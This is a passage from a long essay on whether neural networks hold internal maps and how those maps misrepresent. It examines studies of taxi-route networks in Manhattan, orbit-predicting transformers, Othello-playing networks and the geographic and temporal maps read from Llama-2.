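These scores measure how far a network departs from the real map or board, but not how far it can depart before it has no map. Suppose five towns lie along a road from west to east in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a delivery robot stores them in a row as 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. If left stands for west, the row has nine of the ten pairs of towns in the right order, with only 3 and 4 swapped. Most people would call it a map with a mistake. A random order gets five pairs right on average, and most people would say it isn't a map. A reversed order gets no pairs right, yet it is a perfect map when read from right to left.

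The score for a random order depends on how freely the reader can interpret it. If the reader can take each row in whichever direction fits better, the average score rises from 5 to about 6.6. If the reader can also choose which entry stands for which town, every order scores 10. This is a small-scale version of Millikan's objection to Cummins.

Even with the reading settled, a fixed threshold is a poor criterion. If a map must get nine relations in ten right, the robot's row just qualifies. But only two of the four pairs of neighbouring towns are still neighbours in the row, so it scores 50% on adjacency. The problem is worse for Manhattan, where streets join fewer than 0.05% of the roughly 21 million ordered pairs of intersections, so a blank map would be right about more than 99.95% of them. The random-walk network would pass a 90% threshold for distinction and fail it for compression,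 so it would have a map by one measure but not the other. Accuracy comes in degrees, as Cummins holds, and no particular degree seems to separate a bad map from no map.

One could instead require a match better than chance. An untrained network scored zero on compression and distinction, so all three taxi networks would count as having maps, though two of the maps would be very bad. This criterion is too generous, because a network can beat chance for reasons unrelated to the streets. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, trained a network on the random walks and tested it after 200 of 300,000 training steps. It scored 0.40 for compression, although only 1.8% of its routes avoided illegal moves. A network can score above zero on compression by giving two routes the same wrong continuations.

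A stricter criterion is that the structure must match its supposed target better than any rival target. If the robot's row lists the towns in order of population, it may be an accurate record of population rather than a mistaken map. Real networks also have such rivals. For example, a network trained on Sudoku solutions organises its information by rows, columns and boxes rather than by cell, according to *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*. For maps, Brenner, Knösche and Scherf (2026) point to the structure of the network's predictions as a possible rival in *Grid-World Representations in Transformers Reflect Predictive Geometry*. Two places could be close together in the activations because similar moves follow them, even if they are far apart on the map.

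The "schess" problem arises again here, because it is hard to decide which rival maps to allow. Vafa and colleagues' reconstructed map fits the random-walk network's routes better than the real Manhattan does, because they built it from those routes. If it counts as a rival, the network has a fairly accurate map of an impossible city, and many of its moves that are illegal in Manhattan are correct in that city.

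Pero and Suárez (2015), in *Varieties of misrepresentation and homomorphism*, give a more general reason to doubt criteria based on structure alone. Andreas Bartels uses *homomorphisms*, mappings that preserve relations but can map several items to the same one, to distinguish representation from misrepresentation and from non-representation. Pero and Suárez reply that homomorphism can't draw these distinctions and that a separate "representational mechanism" does. The robot's row, for instance, would match nine of the ten pairs even if the robot never used it.

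### Similarity that explains success

Success-based accounts such as Shea's require the match to explain what the system achieves. Suppose the robot drives east whenever its destination is to the right of its current town in the row. It will set off in the right direction on every trip except those between towns 3 and 4, and swapping those two entries would fix those trips, so on these accounts the row is a map with an error. With a random order, the robot would on average choose the right direction no more often than by tossing a coin.

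This criterion also applies to the reversed row, which is a perfect map for a robot that reads it from right to left. A robot that reads it from left to right will always go the wrong way, and whether the row is a bad map or no map for that robot depends on its history. If the row worked until someone reversed it, it now misrepresents every pair. If it never helped the robot get anywhere, nothing has made it a map of the road.

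Outputs alone are not enough to apply this criterion to the taxi networks. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg list the taxi study among searches for internal models of real geography, but its compression and distinction metrics are computed from outputs, not from the network's internal states. Two networks with identical outputs would get identical scores, even if one used an internal map and the other a table of routes.

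*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) adapts both measures to a network's internal units. If $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the sets of units active after two prompts that lead to the same state, compression is

$$\frac{|N_1 \cap N_2|}{|N_1 \cup N_2|}$$

For prompts that lead to different states, distinction is one minus this fraction. Like probes, these measures can't show that the network uses what it encodes.

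### Inside the random-walk network

Beckmann and colleagues tested this with interventions in the random-walk network from the original study. To get a direction in activation space for each intersection, they averaged the network's activations over many visits to it and subtracted the average over all intersections. At layer 18, these directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

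They then tried to change where the network represented the taxi as being. They chose two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the destination but in different directions. With the taxi at X, they edited the activations $x$ in layer 11:

$$x \leftarrow x + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

Here $u_T$ and $u_X$ are the directions for the two intersections. With the edit, in 93% of 200 test cases, the network chose the move that leads from T to the destination. It never chose that move without the edit, and it chose it 8% of the time when the edit used the directions of random intersections instead.

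To test for streets, they inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the network a move, and recorded which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first out of 4,516 candidates for 76.6% of the streets they tested, and in the top five for 93.3%. The network also seems to use these connections to keep track of the taxi. When they removed its record of earlier positions but left the moves, they could read the current position with only 14.8% accuracy, down from 99.8%. So the network apparently updates a running position instead of recalculating it from the list of moves each time.

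This is good evidence that the network exploits a structural correspondence. Transitions between its internal positions mirror the streets between intersections, and it relies on them to choose legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues could also read latitude and longitude from the directions very accurately, but they did not show that the network uses this layout. The structure they showed it using is therefore closer to a diagram of connections than to a scale map.

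The network makes illegal moves mainly because it stops representing the taxi's position reliably. The activation directions for different intersections overlap, so when the signal for the true position is weak and the activations are noisy, the network can produce moves that are legal only at another intersection. This tends to happen when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. Such states made up 0.1% of the states in ordinary routes and 5.4% of those in routes like the ones used to reconstruct the map, but they accounted for 57.4% of the routes that ended in an illegal move.

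When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position after every move, the share of routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The success rate with adversarial detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. The network still failed often, so either it has other faults or the edit only partly restored its position.

MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) described the original result as near-perfect directions without an accurate internal map. That description now looks wrong for the random-walk network, which has a good map but often misrepresents where the taxi is on it. Kiefer and Hohwy also distinguish this kind of mistake from having a map with the wrong structure.

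It can still be hard, though, to tell whether the network misrepresents position or doesn't represent it at all. In about 25% of the illegal moves that Beckmann and colleagues classified, the strongest signal was for a wrong intersection whose direction resembled the true one's. These are clear cases of misrepresentation. In another 24%, the true intersection had the strongest signal, but weaker signals for others still favoured an illegal move. In 29%, the strongest signal was for an intersection with almost no resemblance to the true one, and the true signal was very weak. It is debatable whether the network still represented any definite position in those cases.

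### What a low compression score measures

The same experiments count against the idea that the random-walk network switches between partial maps. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, 94 of which failed it. In every pair, the activations at the end of both routes indicated the same correct intersection. When they kept pairs of routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The failures therefore seem to arise later, as the network loses its position during a long continuation.

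The scoring makes this worse because a single step with too low a probability was enough to fail a pair of routes. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked them after the other, so if each continuation has 80 steps, the pair has 2,400 opportunities to fail.

Better training improves the scores. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller networks on the same random walks, but with six passes through the data instead of the one Vafa and colleagues used. An ordinary network scored 0.65 for compression, and 85% of its routes stayed valid when random detours replaced 75% of its moves. A network that also learned to predict its own next activations scored 0.71, and 95% of its routes stayed valid. Its reconstructed map had only a few false streets, most of them local.

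But a better map reconstructed from outputs does not necessarily mean a better map inside the network. Beckmann and colleagues ran the original compression test on these two networks and got lower scores, 0.52 and 0.56. They also found that the smaller networks' internal maps were about as accurate as the large one's. The main difference was that the smaller networks lost their position less often, at 0.56% and 0.24% of steps, compared with 1.52% for the large network.

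### The networks trained on shortest paths

The case that the other two taxi networks have no map is stronger. With the method that had worked well on random walks, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify the taxi's position at only 12.7% of intersections for the shortest-path network and 17.1% for the noisy one. Editing the position produced the intended move in 26.8% and 31.5% of cases, up from 3.8% and 6.3% without an edit. Both networks did have a usable representation of the direction to the destination, which may help explain how they find good routes without much of a map.

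A linear probe recovered the shortest-path network's position 92.3% of the time, close to Vafa and colleagues' 91%, so the activations contain that information. But editing along the probe's directions changed the network's moves less reliably than editing along the averaged directions. The network may therefore use its position in a form that neither method captures well.

Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar contrast in much smaller worlds. They trained networks on 4×4 grids whose squares had new names each time. In a network trained on random walks, the activations came to encode each square's coordinates. To test whether this network still depended on the list of directions, they erased the activations for past directions at different layers and had it complete loops of 4 to 12 steps. Its accuracy was near zero when they erased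 them in the early layers but 100% from layer 8 onwards, so by then it had combined the directions into a position. Networks trained to find shortest paths depended on the directions in every layer. One of them solved every problem of the kind it had trained on but only 3.6% of those that required crossing a 5×5 grid from edge to edge.

If the shortest-path taxi networks work this way, they may estimate the taxi's position from the list of moves without representing most of the streets. By the success-based criterion, they would then have partial maps at most. In the shortest-path network, editing the position worked more than half the time at 14.9% of the intersections tested, and a wrong move there could come from a false representation. Elsewhere, nobody has yet found an internal map that could be wrong, so the illegal moves these networks make after a detour more plausibly come from a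 missing representation than from a false one.

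## Networks that match a different structure in orbits and in Othello

A network that seems to have a bad map, or none, may have an accurate representation of something the researcher did not test for. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports two possible examples. In one, a network that predicts the positions of planets almost perfectly gets the forces on them wrong. In the other, networks trained on Othello get some discs wrong when they reproduce the board, but the incorrect board often has exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

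### A network that predicts orbits

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His model predicted orbits very precisely, but it didn't explain them and was no help with other kinds of motion. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from general laws. According to his law of gravitation, the force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a sun of mass $m_2$ at a distance $r$ is

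$$F = G\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. A system that predicts orbits well might therefore rely on the shape of the orbit, on the force, or on something else.

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the same type of network as Othello-GPT, with 109 million adjustable parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems its $R^2$ was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. A high $R^2$ is easier to reach than it sounds because planets move little between observations, but the network's squared error one step ahead was also about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

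### Testing a network by what it learns next

Vafa and colleagues examined the network's *inductive bias*, its tendency to extrapolate from limited data in some ways and not others, to find out what it had learned besides how to predict positions. They reasoned that someone who knows Newton's mechanics will generalise from a few examples differently from someone who knows only the shapes of orbits.

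Their *inductive bias probe* compares copies of a network after further training, instead of reading a board from activations. The researchers first choose a structure to test for, here the planet's state in Newton's mechanics (its relative position and velocity, and the masses). They then invent 100 small tasks with 100 examples each, in which the correct answer is a simple function of that state. For each task they *fine-tune* a fresh copy of the network, meaning they continue its training on the new examples. Finally, they give all 100 copies the same new inputs and compare the answers.

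Many functions fit 100 examples, so no single answer to a new input is correct. Vafa and colleagues look instead at which inputs receive similar answers. Let $\hat{m}_D(x)$ be the answer that the copy fine-tuned on task $D$ gives to input $x$. For orbits, the similarity of two inputs is

$$\hat{I}(x_i,x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\left[\left(\hat{m}_D(x_i)-\hat{m}_D(x_j)\right)^2\right]$$

which is the average squared difference between their answers across tasks, with a minus sign so that higher values mean more similar answers. If the network extrapolates from the Newtonian state, inputs with similar states should get similar answers in task after task. Vafa and colleagues compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. The network did not match it. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in very similar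 ones.

### Five false laws of gravity

They also tested force directly. They fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true force vectors for the planets of our own solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and applied *symbolic regression*, a method that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. Five samples of the network's answers gave five formulas:

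| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{\frac{1}{r}+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos\left(\sin\left(\frac{0.48}{m_1}\right)\right)$ |
| 4 | $\sin\left(r+8569.2+\frac{1}{m_1}\right)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

When they repeated the procedure with an oracle, it recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

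One fine-tuned network produced all five samples, and it computes a single function of its input, so nothing in the network changed from one sample to the next. Vafa and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. More probably, no short formula fits the network's function well, and the search found a different poor fit each time. The formulas suggest this. Three of them leave out distance, so the force on a planet would stay the same all along its orbit. The second formula is practically a constant. The simulated planets have at most a thousandth of our sun's mass, and if $m_1$ is in solar masses, the formula gives about 0.54 for every one of them.

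In the test on our own solar system, the network did badly even though Vafa and colleagues removed the effect of the planets' masses by scaling the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1. Without that scaling, the network might have done badly because it had no way of knowing the masses, since a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit. The oracle received the masses as part of the state. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motions do depend on both masses. The formula was then $F \propto m_1/e^r$, which at least weakens with distance but is still wrong.

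### Whether fine-tuning caused the errors

A more serious objection is that fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to test. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of getting the force out of the network. The table gives the correlation with the true force on orbits unlike those in training:

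| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the positions alone | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

The force was fairly easy to read from the original network but almost impossible to read from the fine-tuned one. Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning had made the activations track the planet's speed and distance less accurately, though not its mass. They attribute this to the narrow range of the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. On this view, the false laws are partly a product of fine-tuning, the researchers' tool, just as a probe error is a product of the probe.

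But this does not show that the original network used Newton's law. For given masses, the force depends only on the planet's position, which the network has to track anyway. A correlation of 0.91 also corresponds to an $R^2$ of at most 0.83, which leaves at least 17% of the variance in the force unexplained.

How well a network learns force also depends on its design. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several networks on 25 force labels per orbit and measured how well the predicted force directions agreed with the true ones. A score of 1 means the directions match, and 0 means they are at right angles. An ordinary next-position network averaged 0.337. A network that used positions relative to the star, and had also learned to predict how its own activations change over time, averaged 0.544. Gravity always points towards the star, whatever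 the masses, so a network that learned only this could score close to 1. These figures come from a single training run and from fine-tuning whole networks, so the objection from Internò and colleagues may apply here too.

### When a network fits ellipses

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked what a network might represent in place of force. They trained transformers on simpler data, with one planet orbiting a fixed star whose mass never varied. These networks received coordinates as continuous numbers, whereas Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues also added noise to the positions during training, which kept small prediction errors from building up. They then varied the *context length*, the number of past positions available to the network.

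Newton's mechanics needs only two. If $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $M$ the star's mass and $\Delta t$ a short interval between steps, then approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\,\frac{GM\,\mathbf{r}_t}{\lVert \mathbf{r}_t \rVert^3}$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the star's pull. Computing the force is therefore useful for a network that can use only two positions. With a hundred positions, a network could instead fit an ellipse through them and continue along the curve.

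Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the force and for the quantities that define the ellipse, such as its length and width:

| Context length | $R^2$ for the ellipse | $R^2$ for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

They call the network with the long context Keplerian and the one with the short context Newtonian. The Keplerian network predicted better over many steps, apparently because a curve through many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. A researcher who judged the networks by their predictions would therefore prefer the one that encodes force less precisely. A survey, *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), concludes more generally from research on orbits that "predictive equivalence is not mechanistic equivalence".

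The two networks differ less than their names suggest. A planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and because the star's mass is fixed in these data, the planet's position determines the force per unit of its mass. Both networks therefore have the information needed to compute the ellipse and the force, and they differ in how directly they encode them. Liu and colleagues used only probes and did not edit the encoded ellipse to check whether the predicted positions moved to a different curve, so they haven't shown that the Keplerian network uses the encoded ellipse to make its predictions.

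### Wrong about force or right about orbits

The network that Vafa and colleagues trained may have accurately represented the shape of orbits before fine-tuning and misrepresented force afterwards. After fine-tuning, its output is supposed to be the force, because the new training rewarded that, so its wrong answers are errors about force. Before fine-tuning, it had learned only to predict positions. On a success-based account such as Shea's, some part of it represented force at that stage only if a match with the force helps to explain why its predictions succeeded. If the network predicted positions by continuing ellipses, no part of it had the function of representing force, so no part misrepresented it.

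The probe results for force also fit this possibility. Even for the Keplerian network, a probe reads force with an $R^2$ of about 0.9, which is higher than the 0.83 that the correlation of Internò and colleagues allows. Reading force that accurately is therefore no evidence that a network is Newtonian.

However, nobody has shown that the original network represents ellipses. Liu and colleagues found them in networks of their own. In the original network, they found that the encoding of the coordinate tokens was only a rough map of space, with an $R^2$ of about 0.86, and that a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clusters in it. In their view, such a poor map rules out a good model of gravity, but they examined only the encoding of the input, and later layers might combine coordinates more accurately. There is therefore reason to doubt that the original network misrepresented force, but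 the ellipse is only a candidate for what it represented.

A researcher could test this candidate by giving a simulated planet a sudden push halfway through a sequence, which would move it onto a new ellipse. A network that computes the force from the latest two positions should follow the new orbit almost at once, while one that fits a single curve to all past positions should err towards the old orbit. The training data contained no such pushes, so a network might do badly just because the sequence is unfamiliar. But if its errors were consistently towards the old ellipse, they would be hard to explain unless the network was using that ellipse.

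### Boards with the same legal moves

In the Othello experiments, the alternative target is the set of legal moves. Chawla and colleagues write $V(B)$ for the set of moves that are legal on board $B$. Two boards belong to the same group if

$$V(B) = V(B')$$

Vafa and colleagues call this grouping the next-token partition. In the earlier example of the line from A to D, black can play A to trap the white discs on B and C. Changing C to black leaves A legal. If this change affects no other move, the two boards are in the same group. The group alone is enough to predict the next legal move.

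In the first of two tests of this idea, Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and fine-tuned them to output the whole board. The networks used Mamba, a design that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. They often got squares wrong, but the predicted board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

This is suggestive, but wrong discs often don't change the legal moves. The result supports the grouping only if the match occurs more often than it would for boards with the same number of randomly placed wrong discs.

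In the second experiment, they used the inductive bias probe. For each task, they gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a copy of the network on 100 examples. They then measured how often a copy gave different answers for two different boards. A network that treats every board separately should do so half the time, since the labels are random. They scaled the results so that this ideal network scores 1 and a network that always gives the same answer scores 0.

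They calculated this score separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. Before scaling, the two quantities are

$$D_{=} = 1 - P\left(\hat{m}_D(x_i)=\hat{m}_D(x_j) \mid B_i \neq B_j,\ V(B_i)=V(B_j)\right)$$

$$D_{\neq} = 1 - P\left(\hat{m}_D(x_i)=\hat{m}_D(x_j) \mid B_i \neq B_j,\ V(B_i)\neq V(B_j)\right)$$

where $B_i$ is the board that results from the moves $x_i$. If a network sorted boards purely by their legal moves, $D_{=}$ would be 0 and $D_{\neq}$ would be 1. If it treated every board separately, both would be 1. Vafa and colleagues tested five network designs:

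| Network design | Same legal moves ($D_{=}$) | Different legal moves ($D_{\neq}$) |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Every network was worse at telling boards apart when they had the same legal moves, and all the differences were statistically significant. The transformer's scores mean that it gave two boards the same answer about 77% of the time when they had the same legal moves, and about 69% of the time when they had different ones. Learning to predict moves seems to have made the transformer worse at telling boards apart. Its overall score for this was 0.624, compared with 0.843 on the same tasks for a transformer with no previous training.

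Other similarities between boards could explain part of the difference. Boards with the same legal moves tend to come from the same stage of the game and have many discs in common. The test set was also narrow, since all the positions came from the first ten moves of openings that lead to one particular board. A better comparison would match the pairs for how many discs differ and whose turn it is.

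### Whether the errors disappear

If a network accurately represents a different target, its apparent errors should disappear when we compare it with that target. The new target should also predict behaviour that the researcher has not yet examined. Comparing the transformer with a grouping of boards by legal moves removes only some of its apparent errors. The transformer scores 0.458 and 0.625, far from the 0 and 1 that a network sorting boards purely by legal moves would score. It distinguishes many boards that have the same legal moves and fails to distinguish many that have different ones.

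The idea that the network represents only the legal moves does worse on the second test. If it were true, learning to predict moves should give the network no advantage in tasks that depend on the other discs. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their networks to predict whether black or white had more discs on the board, which the legal moves do not determine. A transformer already trained to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, while one with no previous training was right 75.4% of the time. Learning to predict moves had evidently given the network useful information about discs in general, including many that had no bearing on the next move.

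Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, help explain how this happens. They trained a transformer on random Othello games and compared squares that affect the legal moves in a position with squares that don't. Linear probes decoded the relevant squares more accurately, and the gap grew in later layers, but they also decoded the irrelevant squares better than chance.

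Rofin and colleagues traced the difference to three ways in which training can lead a network to represent a square. Representing the square may help the network predict the next move. It may also help with later predictions, because the network's computations for later moves can use its activations from earlier ones. Finally, the network uses the same weights at every point in the game, so what it learns about squares in positions where they matter carries over to positions where they don't. For irrelevant squares, the contribution from predicting the next move was indistinguishable from zero, but the other two were positive.

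The line from A to D shows why a disc that is irrelevant now can matter later. Suppose C also lies in a column with an empty square X above it and a white disc below it on the edge of the board. On black's turn, this column doesn't make X a legal move, whichever colour C is. If black plays elsewhere and these discs stay the same, white can then play X to trap C, but only if C is black. The two boards therefore allow the same moves now but different moves a turn later. A network that kept only the group would have to work out C's colour again from the list of moves.

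The transformer is therefore better described as representing the board inaccurately than as representing the legal moves accurately. Its errors about the board are concentrated where they do the least harm to the next prediction, as we would expect if a representation only has to be as accurate as its task requires.

### Choosing a target to fit the errors

The danger in looking for a different target is that a researcher can explain away any error by choosing a target that the network happens to match. This is a more technical form of the "schess" defence of Cummins's chess program. It is especially easy with groupings, because whenever the network confuses two boards, the researcher can put them in the same group and call the confusion correct. If all boards end up in one group, nothing the network does can count as confusing two boards.

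Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that researchers using the inductive bias probe have to specify the structure to test for, and that this is a limitation for anyone trying to find the exact representation a network uses.

One safeguard is to fix the target before looking at new data. The search fitted the first of the five formulas to one sample and produced a different formula for the next. Unless the first formula also predicts the network's answers in other samples, it merely describes the answers it was fitted to, and it doesn't show that the network accurately represents force in a universe where that formula holds. A long formula can fit almost any sample, so a good fit alone is weak evidence of what the network represents.

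A researcher should also have a reason, independent of the errors, for proposing the target. Grouping by legal moves meets this condition, even though it fit the transformer only in part, because Vafa and colleagues derived the grouping from the task of predicting the next move. Ellipses meet it too, because every orbit in the training data was an ellipse.

Coarse targets are easier to match, so they need a further check. Grouping boards by their legal moves should account for the network's confusions better than other groupings with about as many groups, such as one based on the number of black discs. If it doesn't, the match may reflect only how much detail the target leaves out.

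Finally, the network has to use the structure in the way the proposed target implies. In the example with X, a researcher could edit the network's representation of C from white to black. The network's predictions for black's next move should stay the same whether it represents the board or only the legal moves, so the researcher would also have to test white's turn. If the network represents the board and carries the edited disc forward, X should become more probable on that turn. The researcher might have to repeat the edit in later layers, as in the earlier experiments with Othello-GPT.

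## Distortions in language models' maps of places and dates

Othello and orbit networks each learn about one small domain. Language models learn to predict text of every kind, and researchers can read something like a map of the world and a timeline of history from their activations, though nobody trained them to produce either. Many places on the map are hundreds of kilometres from their true positions, and many dates are off by decades. Because the true coordinates and dates are on record, researchers have less freedom to choose a target that fits the errors, though one can still ask whether the target is the world or the text. But the map has no scale, so a city may look misplaced only because of how a researcher reads the map.

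### Reading coordinates and dates off Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, worked with models that others had already trained, the Llama-2 family and the smaller Pythia models. They gave a model a name, such as "Caspian Sea" or "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", and recorded the activations for its last token. They then trained linear probes to turn these activations into a latitude and longitude or a date. The table gives the $R^2$ on names that the probes had not seen, for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters:

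| Dataset | Names | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books since 1950 | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines, 2010 to 2020 | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

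Probe accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Two-layer probes did little or no better than linear ones. The Pythia models scored lower than the Llama-2 models, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama-2.

Readings with an $R^2$ of about 0.9 can still have large errors. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis for the 7B model and also reported errors in kilometres and years. The 5,984 test places that also appear in a Wikipedia-based collection of vectors are easier to read than the rest, yet half of their readings were more than 758 km from the true position. Half of the readings for death years were off by more than 95 years, over a range of nearly 2,800 years.

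### Whether the map is more than a list of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could produce a good map from a network that has none. If the network had only a separate signal for each country, the probe could learn each country's coordinates from its training examples and place every French town in the middle of France. The resulting map would look very accurate. Barenholtz calculates that guessing the average coordinates of each place's true country gives an $R^2$ of about 0.96, which is higher than probes achieve on any of the Llama-2 models.

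To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe with one country left out at a time, and did the same with US states, New York boroughs and centuries. They scored each place by the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true position than it put the place itself. Random guesses would average 0.5. For the 70B model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was left out. It rose from 0.121 to 0.188 for US states and from 0.262 to 0.433 for New York boroughs, but only from 0.115 to 0.119 for centuries. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the network has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into ours.

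Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probe's training data, with much worse results. Without the Americas, the median error in longitude for the 7B model was 152.5 degrees, compared with 8 degrees when the probe was trained on places from every continent. Across the omitted continents, guessing the average coordinates would have been more accurate than using the probe.

He also ran the same analysis on static word embeddings, which capture which words tend to appear near each other in a body of text and don't process context. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which are separate for places that share a name, reached 0.79. These entry vectors did as well as Llama-2-7B for year of death, but their median error for places was 2,448 km. Barenholtz concludes that accurate decoding isn't enough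 to tell a representation of the world from associations between words.

He is right about decoding, but a structure that comes from word associations can still be a map. If neighbouring cities tend to appear in similar contexts, the associations between their names may match the distances between them, and a network could use that match.

The map is weakest within countries. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the positions read from the model and the true positions, then correlated what remained. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. The correlation for death years within centuries was 0.12. The map seems to group places by country but arrange them poorly within each one.

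Another of his results suggests that the probe causes part of the jumble. When he removed everything in the activations that a linear model could predict from the country and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. So the activations contained more information about positions within countries than the first probe had extracted. This is probably because about 96% of the variation in coordinates lies between countries, so a probe can fit the coordinates well without getting positions within countries right. The correlation within centuries barely changed, at 0.13, so this explanation doesn't seem to apply to dates.

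### Misplaced landmarks and compressed centuries

Some distortions affect particular places. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, studied commercial models that turn a text into a single vector. For pairs of places at opposite ends of the world, they subtracted one place's vector from the other's and ranked all other places along the resulting direction, without training a probe. This put Stonehenge and Machu Picchu close to their true positions, but the Statue of Liberty far from New York. The researchers suggest that the error may come from the statue's many replicas around the world or from the common words in its name.

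They also found that the map preserved the order of cities better in some regions than in others. They measured this with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for an unrelated one. For cities from Manhattan east to Budapest, $\tau$ was 0.79, and from Tokyo east to Manhattan it was 0.85. Between Budapest and Tokyo it was only 0.45, perhaps because many of the cities there are close together.

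Time shows a more regular distortion. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 language models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. The larger models tended to treat years as more alike the further they were from the present. For two years $i$ and $j$ on the same side of a reference year $R$, the formula that best predicted most models' ratings was

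$$d(i,j) = \big|\log|R-i| - \log|R-j|\big|$$

with $R$ set to 2025. On this scale, the ten years from 2005 to 2015 have a length of $\log(20/10) \approx 0.69$, while those from 1615 to 1625 have a length of $\log(410/400) \approx 0.025$. The recent decade is about 28 times as long. The researchers found a similar pattern inside the ten models whose activations they could inspect. In one layer of Qwen2.5-72B, the logarithm of the distance from 2025 accounted for about 76% of the variation in the activity of time-related neurons across past years. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports logarithmic compression for numbers and spatial magnitudes in Llama and Mistral models, though durations fit the pattern less well.

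This links a model's stated judgments with its internal timeline, but neither is necessarily wrong. A slide rule squeezes large numbers together and still gives correct answers, because its user reads it on a logarithmic scale. If later layers read the timeline in a similar way, 1615 and 1625 are in the right places. Compression still makes mistakes more likely, because the same small disturbance in the activations would shift a date in the 1600s by many more years than a recent date.

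Newer models also identify places more accurately at large scales than small ones. *GPSBench* (2026) tested how well 14 models name the place at given coordinates. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country 96.5% of the time, the right province 72.9% and the right city 23.0%. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 81.1%, 61.2% and 12.9%. Llama-2's internal map is likewise much better at countries than at positions within them. The similarity is weak evidence that such a map produces the newer models' answers, because cities far outnumber countries and almost any method would do worse on them.

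### How word statistics produce circles, curves and sheets

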